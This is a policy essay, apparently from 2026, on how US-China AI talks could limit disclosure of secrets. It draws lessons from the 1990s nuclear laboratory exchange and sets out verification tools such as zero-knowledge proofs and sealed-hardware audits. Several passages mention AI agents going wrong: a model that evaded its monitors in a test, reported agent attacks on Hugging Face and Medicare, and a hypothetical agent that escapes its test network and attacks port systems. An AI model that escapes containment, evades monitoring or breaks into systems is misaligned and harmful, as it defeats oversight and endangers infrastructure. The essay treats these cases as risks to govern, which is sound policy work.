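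The Bush administration tried to revive the exchange. Late in 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that oversaw the American weapons laboratories, wrote to China to propose it. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's nuclear program, would agree only if an American letter said that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because many still believed the Cox report.

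Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that the Cox report had humiliated the laboratory's scientists. Chinese newspapers had repeated the claim that China's best warheads were copies, and even the designers' relatives seemed to believe it. Fifteen years after the report, China still wanted an apology for the allegations, and the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that the exchanges should restart with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

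### What the Americans learned

The committee said little about what Americans had learned in China. In June 1990 Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at Los Alamos, toured Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories with four other Americans. The Chinese knew that three of the five visitors worked in intelligence. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says that Yang arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities.

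Stillman made nine trips to China in the 1990s, some after he had retired. The Washington Post reported in 2001 that he had collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapons scientists, photographed their facilities and briefed American intelligence after each trip. He came to believe that the Chinese had made most of their advances themselves. The US government then stopped him from publishing parts of his book about the visits.

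Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who twice visited the Chinese weapons laboratory, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, he says that his hosts were at least as forthcoming as Americans were with Chinese visitors. They were presumably open because a country with a small arsenal may want its rival to know that its weapons work, and because Yang's circle wanted American scientific contacts badly enough to give access in return.

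Visits are a limited source of intelligence. When Hecker's delegation was at the Chinese laboratory in October 1994, its hosts were conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge. The Chinese had told him that they needed a few more tests to improve safety. According to Hui Zhang's history of the program, that week's test served mainly to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead, though a test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive. The committee's claim that Chinese scientists had misled their visitors therefore had some basis, although what the scientists said was partly true.

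### Did the exchange leak secrets?

Most of the losses that the committee described happened before the exchange began, or outside it.

| Alleged loss | Date | Connection with the exchange of 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Design information on the W-70, a "neutron bomb" | Late 1970s | None: too early |
| Classified research on tiny fusion explosions, from the physicist Peter Lee | 1985 | None: too early |
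| Design information on the W-88 | 1995 or earlier | None: before the first workshop |
| Research on detecting submarines, also from Lee | May 1997 | Lee worked for a private contractor, but spoke at an institute that took part |
| A hint given by an American scientist lecturing in China | Not stated | The scientist was on a laboratory exchange |
| A theft that the committee could not describe publicly | Mid-1990s | Unknown |

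The W-88 document reportedly dated from 1988, so its contents could not have come from workshops that started years later. The date doesn't rule out the informal visits of the 1980s, which had less supervision.

Peter Lee's case is the best-documented example of a scientist giving secrets away in conversation. During a lecture in China in 1985, he answered questions about classified fusion research and drew diagrams of it. He pleaded guilty to this in 1997 and served a year in a halfway house. In May 1997 he also lectured at the Beijing institute that uses computers to design China's warheads. A month later, at a workshop in the United States, the same institute began a joint atmospheric modeling project with Livermore and Los Alamos. Lee was working for a private contractor by then, but a Chinese scientist who heard him in May could have met the Americans from the exchange in June.

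The public version of the Cox report describes only one specific leak involving a laboratory exchange. Chinese scientists pressed an American lecturer to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. He knew the answer was classified and offered an analogy instead, then saw from their faces that they had understood. Critics of the report often leave out this story. Panofsky writes that the committee presented no evidence of any loss through laboratory visits, which is too strong. But the committee gave no name, date or subject, and it also used "lab-to-lab" for the contacts of the 1980s, so the story may not concern the later program.

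The critics are more convincing on other points. Johnston and colleagues object that the committee never said how much of the supposedly stolen information was already public, which makes the damage impossible to judge. They also doubt that China could have fielded a new warhead from stolen data without testing it. In its discussion of warhead theft, the committee even cited the Chinese premier's warm words at a November 1998 meeting on basic physics, which Panofsky had attended.

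Some of the critics were defending their own work. Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, says in *The Cox Report and the US* (1999) that everyone who set up the exchange recognized the risk and acted from the start to control it. Hecker and Panofsky had also spent years building contacts with China.

The most useful judgment came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the secret evidence for the CIA director in April 1999. The panel found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88 warhead, and that this had probably sped up China's nuclear weapons work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel couldn't separate the contributions of espionage, contacts with scientists, publications, press leaks and China's own research.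 It recommended a proper assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their value for safety.

The public evidence doesn't show that the supervised exchange of 1995–98 leaked any weapons secret, and its work would have given few opportunities for a leak, though nobody can rule out a careless remark over dinner. Suspicion about losses that had mostly happened elsewhere ended the program.

Hecker defends the exchange, but his account supports its critics better than most of the arguments in the Cox report do. He thinks the Chinese visitors of the 1980s and 1990s cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories trained people, checked computer codes against experiments and did good science. China then rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. The visitors could learn this without a leak, because the Americans showed it willingly and much of it was public.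 If Hecker is right, a program can protect every classified fact and still help a rival become more capable. A Chinese AI company might likewise learn more from watching how an American team organizes its research than from any test result.

### The political risk for an AI exchange

The nuclear exchange was easy to blame because its delegate lists, dates and photographs were on record, whereas whoever gave China the W-88 information left almost no trace. An AI exchange would have the same problem. If a Chinese model suddenly matched the best American one, the cause might be distillation, theft by an employee or good Chinese engineering, but the minutes of a meeting in Geneva would be the easiest evidence for a congressional committee to find. Even if the exchange began with a perfect record, a scandal at a company that had never taken part could still damage it.

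Supporters of the nuclear exchange were also at a disadvantage in public because much of what the United States gained was intelligence on China's weapons program, which they couldn't discuss, while the accusations were on the front page. In an AI exchange, officials could prepare for this by commissioning an independent review of the risks and benefits in the first year. They could also choose at least one early project with results they can publish. A finding that testers in both countries had missed the same dangerous flaw in a model anyone can download would be easier to defend than a secret briefing.

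General Qian's two conditions suggest another precaution. The two governments could state in writing at the start, when this is easy to do, that the exchange is lawful and serves both of them. By 2005 no American official could sign such a statement. The wording matters to China as well, since its AI engineers might resent being called thieves as much as its bomb designers did. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of building their models on stolen answers. If it repeated the charge against a company whose experts were taking part in the talks, Beijing might withdraw them.

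Accusations can also last for decades. The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics still blamed the laboratory exchange, along with espionage, for China's progress on warheads. Even after the break with the United States, China had a partner in Russia. Chinese and Russian weapons scientists had worked together since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory wrote to two Russian weapons institutes about their long and continuing cooperation. Hecker says that work dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, not with guarding nuclear material. The United States lost its insight into the Chinese laboratory and its chance to improve security there directly. Work with China's civilian institutes did resume, and some of the benefit probably reached the military side.

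Unofficial contacts survived better. The Cox report didn't disturb the relations that John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, had with China's nuclear organizations. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he spent years discussing nuclear terrorism and North Korea with the same Chinese scientists who could no longer meet the American laboratories officially. When China restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, most of the workshops moved to a Stanford building at Peking University. Experts from both countries met again near Beijing in July 2026, although NTI, the American group that helped host them, says that rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security. Chinese AI engineers now face travel limits too, so an unofficial AI dialogue may also need a venue in China if it is to survive a scandal.

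## Which rules about topics, people and wording limit disclosure?

The officials who supervised the nuclear laboratory exchange approved its topics one by one, kept the list of participants short and avoided bomb design. Diplomats preparing AI talks can use much the same methods. Most of these methods take time or make the talks less useful, and most stop working once a delegate improvises.

### Safer subjects

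Guest and Williams judge most subjects by whether discussing them could cause proliferation or accidentally reveal capabilities. They consider proliferation unlikely if people can discuss the subject without non-public technical details of AI systems. Accidentally revealing capabilities is unlikely if the discussion doesn't require non-public information about how capable anyone's systems are. The lower-risk subjects they identify fall under seven themes, each with a point at which the risk rises.

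| Theme | What delegates could discuss | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to organize risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming | Details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Shared bans, and whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
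| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold dangerous results | How a company guards its model weights |
| Paths to disaster | What published research implies about accidents and misuse | New problems seen only in a secret model |
| Technical safety | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact, stop them seeking power and detect abnormal behavior | Methods that also make a model more useful |
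| Testing | How much access auditors need, and how to test for escape from oversight | Tests of offensive abilities |

For technical safety, Guest and Williams ask whether a method would also make AI more useful. By this test, research on how AI systems interact is relatively safe to discuss. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which fairly simple trading programs disrupted the financial markets. If a Chinese supplier's AI agent negotiates with an American retailer's, neither country can make the exchange safe alone.

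A delegate can reveal sensitive information even when answering a question about a subject on the list. National regulation is on it, for example, and an American might reasonably ask why China tightened a registration rule in June. If the reason is that a model did something alarming in May, the Chinese delegate has to disclose that or give an incomplete answer. Guest and Williams also concede that several of these discussions would be more productive if participants could cite non-public information.

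Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, would let delegates share more. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This test is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because nobody can measure safety and capability in comparable percentages, especially before the other side has tried the technique. Officials can more easily check whether a fact is already public. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan proposes that the two sides discuss their broader approach to testing instead.

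### A fixed agenda, public documents and invented cases

A delegation that asks to add a danger to the agenda shows that it cares about that danger. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a list once and working through all of it at every meeting, with equal time for each item. Raising a topic would then be no evidence of a secret model. The drawback is that eight dangers in a six-hour day get 45 minutes each, including any that nobody is worried about.

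To make room for urgent matters, each side could name two subjects for a longer session, one it wants to discuss and one drawn by lot from the other seven. The other side would have an even chance of guessing which was which. This works for a meeting or two. If cyberattacks were on the American list three times in a row, the Chinese would conclude that the Americans had chosen the subject, because random draws would produce that result only once in 343 tries. Delegates can also reveal their side's choice by bringing their best expert for one subject, or by asking ten questions about it and none about the other.

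The two sides can discuss public documents without revealing anything new. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing" at an event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including through discussions based on public information, and share more over time. They could, for example, discuss the July 2026 attack in which some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each delegation could read the published accounts and explain which of its offices would have handled such a case. But the Americans would have to avoid filling gaps in those accounts, even when a Chinese delegate gets a detail wrong.

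American and Chinese delegates could use an invented case to work out whom they would call in an emergency, and how quickly, without mentioning any real model. For example, an essay in Lawfare describes a scenario in which an advanced AI in a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure.

Experts tend to correct unrealistic details in hypothetical cases, though. If a tester objects that no model would attempt the stock market first, her listeners will want to know how she knows. Outsiders, perhaps academics from Singapore, could write the cases, and delegates could agree to accept the technical premises. Their answers would still reveal something about how their governments would respond in a crisis, which is part of the purpose.

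### Clearing the words in advance

The Pentagon and other American agencies employ foreign-disclosure officers, who decide what officials may show or tell another government. For an AI meeting, they would review the slides, the talking points and a list of likely questions. Almost nothing classified could go to China, so the hard decisions would be about unclassified details, such as how long a test runs.

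China's revised secrecy law, which took effect in May 2024, protects both state secrets and "work secrets", a separate category of information that could do harm if it got out. A Chinese official who is unsure whether something counts as a work secret has good reason to say nothing.

A reviewer who reads one document at a time can miss what several reveal together, such as how fast American testers have to add harder problems. Reviewers can catch this by keeping a record of everything American officials have told the Chinese side and checking new material against it, although the record itself would be worth stealing.

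Reviewers also cannot clear answers in advance to questions that nobody expected. Delegates could offer to reply in writing, which gives the reviewers time, but if they do so only when a question touches a secret, the offer reveals where the secrets are. They would do better to answer most technical questions in writing. This would make the discussion slower and duller, and the Americans would lose some of the unguarded reactions that make meetings informative.

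**Company review.** The Carnegie Endowment recommends that companies help officials spot revealing details, but those companies also have their own interests. For example, a briefing might describe the tools that made an American model better at hacking and report that the model evaded its monitors in a test. The developer might ask the government to cut both details. Cutting the description of the tools protects the country, but cutting the report of evasion may mainly protect the company's reputation, and it removes the warning that Chinese testers most need.

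The government could require companies to submit any objections in writing within a few days, identifying particular sentences and explaining who could misuse the information and how. An official would then rule on each objection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models, is the natural choice for this role, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and may hesitate to overrule them. Companies would also learn from the review what their government plans to say to China, so each developer should see only the passages about its own models.

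### Briefing, debriefing and unofficial talks

Warning delegates about specific secrets can increase the risk of disclosure. If officials tell a delegate never to mention a delayed model, she learns that there is one and could reveal it. It is safer to give delegates categories to avoid, such as test results and release dates, and to choose people who don't know the most sensitive facts. But an expert who knows too little can't judge what the other side tells her.

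MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They mention a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's highest body, and they think Washington should send someone of equal rank as well as its experts. Pairing also offers some protection against disclosure. If every technical question goes first to the head of delegation, the expert has a moment to think. A third person can be assigned to interrupt, as Ogarkov did when his colleagues discussed Soviet missiles.

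Debriefing delegates can correct mistaken impressions of the other side and catch leaks. Officials should ask each delegate, separately and on the same day, what the Chinese side asked and how the delegate answered. Three delegates may each have been asked about the same data center and thought nothing of it. By comparing their accounts, officials can see what the Chinese side wants to know and how much it has learned. Civil servants are easy to debrief, but a professor may refuse because she does not want to become an informant or lose the trust of Chinese colleagues. One who often travels to China may also have reason to fear the consequences of cooperating.

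Professors are still useful because their governments can disown what they say. R. David Edelman, a veteran of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said on a Brookings podcast that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He added that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study. An American professor could, for example, propose a 48-hour reporting deadline, and if the Chinese participants reacted badly, the US government would not have offered anything.

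The drawback of sending a professor to unofficial talks is that no disclosure officer reads her slides. Guest and Williams note that AI companies might not want their employees to attend such meetings, in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally. Sheehan would therefore use unofficial talks for less sensitive subjects. This seems right for technical matters, but the professor is the safer choice for testing a negotiating idea because she doesn't know the government's real limit. Unofficial talks also can't replace official ones. Chan argued in October that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if official dialogue achieves little at first.

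### Taking turns or working in parallel

Two rivals can limit their losses by exchanging information in small steps. Each hands over one modest item and waits for something comparable before offering the next. If the Chinese accept the first item and give nothing in return, the Americans have lost only that item. The two sides must agree on what is comparable, though, and a side that has already received what it wanted most can stop.

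Taking turns also puts pressure on delegates, because people who have just heard something valuable feel they owe something in return. Intelligence officers exploit that feeling when they trade confidences. Each delegation should therefore decide before the meeting what it is willing to share, and hold some of it back if the other side offers too little.

Sheehan prefers what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each government takes the precautions it thinks its own security requires, whatever the other does, and the two explain their precautions to each other. MacCarthy and Schonander take up the idea and see a precedent in Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for adopting it.

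Sheehan mainly argues that a country that accepts safety measures as a half-hearted concession will not carry them out well. If Chinese officials only want to offer safety measures in exchange for chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away. He accepts that the Americans can't take China's word for what it is doing, but he thinks a long enough discussion usually shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger.

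The weakness is that one side can listen without contributing. That matters little when the Americans describe how they organize testing and the Chinese describe their system for registering models, much of which is public. It matters more for facts that took work to obtain, so taking turns seems better for those. Each side might bring one written review of an accident to every meeting, and a government that arrived without one would hear nothing that day.

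### What would the incident channel carry?

Wording matters most in the September agreement's incident channel, because an official may have to write to a rival government urgently and at any hour. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Bessent described the channel's purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency". In November he spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* said that the proposed channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models. The governments have not published a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a form for the message.

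Lonergan classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. A government can stay silent without breaking any rule, so it will report only what it thinks is worth reporting.

Sheehan hopes for a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might, but he has not published a detailed design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The method would help a government decide when to send a warning. But officials should be careful about sharing their list of signs, because a rival would learn from it what they are not watching for.

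The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Guest and Williams wrote their study, has published a fuller proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. The paper defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would carry only technical facts, not accusations, intelligence or policy arguments, and each side would use it voluntarily.

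Their definition sets a high threshold. An OpenAI model's entry into Australia's Medicare service probably would not have met it, because the direct effects were minor. The definition also excludes a series of small failures that together suggest a more serious problem. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a workable threshold has to cover such patterns, and that whoever writes it must know who holds the necessary data at each stage. A high threshold protects secrets because most failures are never reported to the other government, but it also gives the two sides less practice.

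Elmgren and Koh would exclude from the warning line any attack that one government clearly attributes to the other. This makes sense because a line full of accusations would soon stop working. But it also means one government could infer blame from the other's silence. If hackers use an AI agent to attack an American bank and Washington sends no warning, Beijing may conclude that Washington blames China.

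They suggest the State Department for the American end, with CAISI supplying the expertise, and the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration for the Chinese end. They chose civilian offices because military lines break down more easily in a political dispute. Calls on the existing Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice, and China did not use it during the 2023 dispute over its balloon. Calls on the older hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military planes collided near Hainan in 2001. In the September agreement, the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Military channels may be better suited to an incident involving an armed drone.

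Elmgren and Koh want the two offices to exchange routine messages as well as emergency ones. Routine messages keep the line working and make it harder for outsiders to tell when there is an emergency. An outsider who notices the first message in eight months can tell that something is wrong, but would learn almost nothing from noticing a message if they went out every week.

A channel also needs people with a reason to meet between emergencies. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes making it part of a standing dialogue that agrees on definitions and reviews incidents afterward, with company representatives in some working groups. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. China canceled those meetings too, in August 2022, and resumed them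 in 2024. Asia Society writes that leaders get "a channel rather than a process" when they endorse an idea without capable agencies behind it.

### What the nuclear centers got right

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one at the State Department and one in Moscow. The centers exchange written notices, while presidents have a separate hotline for crises. The two governments agreed in advance on what each kind of notice must contain. By early 2023 Washington and Moscow had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone.

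Rules about what a notice must contain can limit what it discloses. Under a 1988 agreement on missile launches, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. For a submarine launch, the sender need only give the launch area as a quarter of an ocean, or a particular sea or bay. This tells the receiver enough to avoid mistaking the test for an attack, without revealing enough to find the submarine. The sender also chooses the size of the landing area, so the notice need not reveal the missile's accuracy.

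A fixed form also limits what omissions reveal. A reader can wonder about everything an official left out of a freely written message, but if every notice has the same six fields, the absence of any other fact reveals nothing.

Missile tests are easier to report than AI accidents because the sender plans them and knows the facts. The first notice of an AI accident would have gaps. A form could let the sender mark any field "not provided", whether it doesn't know the answer or doesn't want to give it, so the receiver couldn't tell which was the reason.

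The nuclear centers have carried other messages. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election, the kind of accusation that Elmgren and Koh would keep off an AI line. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending notices under that treaty but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches, which was the narrowest exchange and the one most obviously useful to both sides.

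### One accident, three notices

Imagine that an AI agent belonging to an American company gets out of its test network at 02:10 UTC on 9 March and begins trying to enter computer systems at ports in several countries, including China. The company notices at 04:30 and calls Washington at 05:10. At 05:40 the American duty officer sends a notice. The shortest version might read:

> An AI agent run by an American company is sending unauthorized traffic to computer networks in several countries, including China. The United States government did not order this. The company is trying to stop it. We will write again within two hours.

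Beijing can tell its network operators to be alert and can hold off retaliating, but it can't find the traffic. It learns that an American agent can operate abroad against its owner's wishes, which would surprise few people after the incidents of 2026. The notice has a more serious weakness. A government that was attacking Chinese ports on purpose would send exactly the same words. A second version adds:

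> The traffic began after 00:00 UTC on 9 March. It comes from the 14 internet addresses below and targets software that schedules cranes and trucks at ports. Blocking these addresses and turning off remote access to the software should stop the attempts we know about.

Now Chinese ports can protect themselves within minutes. The notice is also more believable, because an attacker would not normally reveal how to stop the attack. But Beijing can also infer more. The addresses may identify the cloud provider and perhaps the AI company, and the target shows that the agent can reach industrial software.

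The duty officer wrote "after 00:00" to hide when the Americans first noticed. The price is that Chinese operators search two extra hours of records. The disguise may fail anyway. If a Chinese port finds an attempt at 02:14 in its own records, Beijing knows that the Americans needed almost three and a half hours to detect the problem and send a warning. The longest version adds:

> The agent runs on a model the company has not released. It escaped through a flaw in the containment software and entered port systems through a flaw the maker has not fixed. We attach a description of both flaws, the agent's instructions and tools, and its full activity log.

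This would help Chinese engineers find copies of the agent at other addresses. It would also show them how capable an unreleased American model is and give them tools to make their own models better at hacking, which is proliferation. They could use the flaw against American ports until the maker repaired it.

The second version is the best default. If copies of the agent started to spread, the Americans could add a description of its traffic pattern, which would let a port recognize a copy without learning how the company built it. They could tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately and send China the fix when it was ready.

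An ordinary disclosure review would take too long, so the reviewers would have to approve the form in advance and let the duty officer fill in its fields without asking anyone. The companies would also have to agree in advance, since the 14 addresses are theirs. The channel's speed also depends on how quickly the company tells its government. If this company had taken three months, as happened with Australia and the Medicare breach, the form would not have arrived until June, however good it was.

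### Would safe talks be worth having?

The main objection to all these rules is that delegates who follow them may have nothing useful left to say. The May 2024 meeting in Geneva looks like an example, since no secret is known to have leaked there and the meeting produced almost no results.

Caution about secrets doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast, and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the drift into politics and trade on the mismatch between the delegations.

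The two governments didn't have the same fears either. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan said that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States", meaning less convinced that AI would soon match people at almost everything, and that this shaped how they regarded American talk of extreme risks. With better preparation, the two sides might have discussed this disagreement openly, which would have been useful and would not have revealed either side's secrets.

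The US refusal to negotiate over export controls may have made the meeting less substantive, but the US would presumably have refused even if it had no secrets to protect.

The delegates in Geneva never reached a technical exchange that strict rules might have ruined, so the Geneva talks are poor evidence for the objection, though they don't refute it. The second notice about the ports is a better test of the objection. It contains no test scores or model names, yet a Chinese port could act on it at once. Talks about who answers the line at night, or what counts as an incident, can be just as safe and nearly as useful.

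Careful choice of subject and wording helps much less when the talks concern unreleased models. If American officials want Beijing to believe that a secret model is dangerous, or that they have limited what it may do, they can either show their evidence, which reveals part of the secret, or withhold it and ask Beijing to take their word.

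## Can a claim be proved without showing what lies behind it?

Since the 1990s, arms-control scientists have worked on measurements that could convince the other side without showing it the evidence. Such measurements would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, in which an inspection detailed enough to detect cheating also reveals too much. The work began with nuclear warheads, and researchers are now adapting it to AI.

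### Information barriers

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. If a treaty limited warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead. A radiation detector can do this, but its detailed readings would also show how the warhead is built.

An information barrier is a device that takes the reading, analyzes it inside a closed box and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why two governments find such a box hard to accept. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure the box passes no secrets to the inspector. The inspector must be sure the host, who probably keeps the box between visits, hasn't rigged it to show green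 every time.

The two sides also have to decide what a green result means. One approach is to check attributes, such as whether the container holds plutonium and at least a certain mass of it. This is fairly easy to agree on, but the host then knows how to cheat. If the minimum is one kilogram, he can put a kilogram of plutonium in a can and keep the warhead. The other approach is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This is much harder to fool, but the device has to handle far more sensitive data.

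Governments have preferred to check attributes. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. According to Glaser and his co-authors, the proposed check covered only whether plutonium was present, whether it met a minimum mass, and whether its mix of isotopes (varieties of plutonium) was within set limits. The initiative ended before either country had put any material under this kind of inspection.

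Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In their 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed country, British officials played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Engineers from the two countries designed an information barrier together. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons could help check a dismantlement without learning how to build a bomb. It didn't settle how inspectors could trust a device that had been in the host's possession.

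### A proof that shows only a match

A zero-knowledge proof never collects the secrets that an information barrier has to collect and then contain. Computer scientists developed such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical claims. The prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, applied the idea to warheads.

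The method sends neutrons through an object toward a row of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel with tiny droplets in it, and a neutron that hits a droplet may turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so a second exposure adds to the first.

Suppose the beam would produce 100 bubbles in each of three detectors if nothing stood in the way. The genuine warhead blocks many of the neutrons, leaving 30, 60 and 45 bubbles. Those three numbers are secret. Before the inspector arrives, the host loads each detector with enough bubbles to bring its total to 100 when the genuine warhead is tested.

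| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a hollow fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Right | 55 | 45 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector counts 100 everywhere, as if the beam had passed through empty air, so she learns nothing about the design from the totals. With the fake, she counts 120 in the middle, so she knows that the object is wrong and roughly where it differs. The host's secrets are safe only if he is honest, which gives him another reason not to cheat.

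A dishonest host would load the detectors to suit the fake, with 20 in the middle instead of 40. The protocol therefore requires two loaded sets, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the object and the other to the template. If the host has prepared one set for the fake and one for the genuine warhead, there is a 50% chance that she will pair them as he hoped. If she doesn't, the middle detectors will read 120 and 80. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, his chance of escaping detection falls to about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

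Neutrons arrive at random, so real counts vary, and that variation could reveal the design. A count that averages 30 typically varies by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), and one that averages 60 by about 7.7. If the host loaded exactly 70 bubbles on the left and 40 in the middle, an inspector who saw many totals could work out the secret numbers from how much each detector's total varied. The host avoids this by loading the detectors with a neutron beam too, so that the loaded counts also vary at random. The total in every detector then varies by the same amount, about 10.

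Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum hidden under a cover. With seven detectors and about 1,200 bubbles in each, the matching object gave a flat result. Three altered arrangements clearly failed. The fourth, in which an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, was less clear, because a genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The experiment supports the principle, but it used no plutonium and tested from only one angle, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a weapon.

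The inspector still has to know that the template is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that she visit a random launch site without notice and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes there. Verifying a claim about an AI model raises the same problem, because even a perfect test can't verify the claim if the company submits the wrong model.

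### Fixing a claim now and revealing it later

The simplest of these tools for AI is the cryptographic commitment. A company runs a file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the other side. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and changing one character would produce a different fingerprint. If the company reveals the file later, the other side can run the same calculation to confirm that it is the original.

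Short secrets need an extra step. If a company committed to a test score between 0 and 100, a rival could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The company prevents this by attaching a long random number to the score before calculating the fingerprint, and later revealing both.

In the hypothetical port accident, the American duty officer could have sent Beijing a commitment to the agent's full activity log without sending the log itself. If he had committed to each entry separately, and Chinese investigators later doubted the American account, Washington could have revealed only the 40 entries about Chinese ports. Beijing could then have confirmed that nobody had rewritten those entries since the morning of the accident, but not that they were accurate in the first place.

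Commitments would also help two testing teams compare ratings of the same downloadable model. Each team would commit to its rating before either revealed one, so neither could change its rating after seeing the other's. A team could still refuse to reveal a rating that turned out to be embarrassing, but the other team would notice.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

To prove something about a secret model, the two sides need to run it where neither can look. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt everything the program works on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before anyone sends it data, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program with a key built into the hardware. This step, called attestation, lets both sides confirm that it is the program they agreed to.

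*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working test of this kind. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the auditor supplies encrypted questions, and the sealed program publishes one signed result. The researchers tried it on Llama 3.1, a small public model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The model ran on ordinary processors at fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and 12 cents on an unsealed graphics chip. The researchers expected sealed graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price.

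Companies have since moved to those chips. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had examined a Google model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see the questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. OpenMined says the testers included Singapore's AI safety institute, which used questions it had never released. In a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, both the model and the questions had been public.

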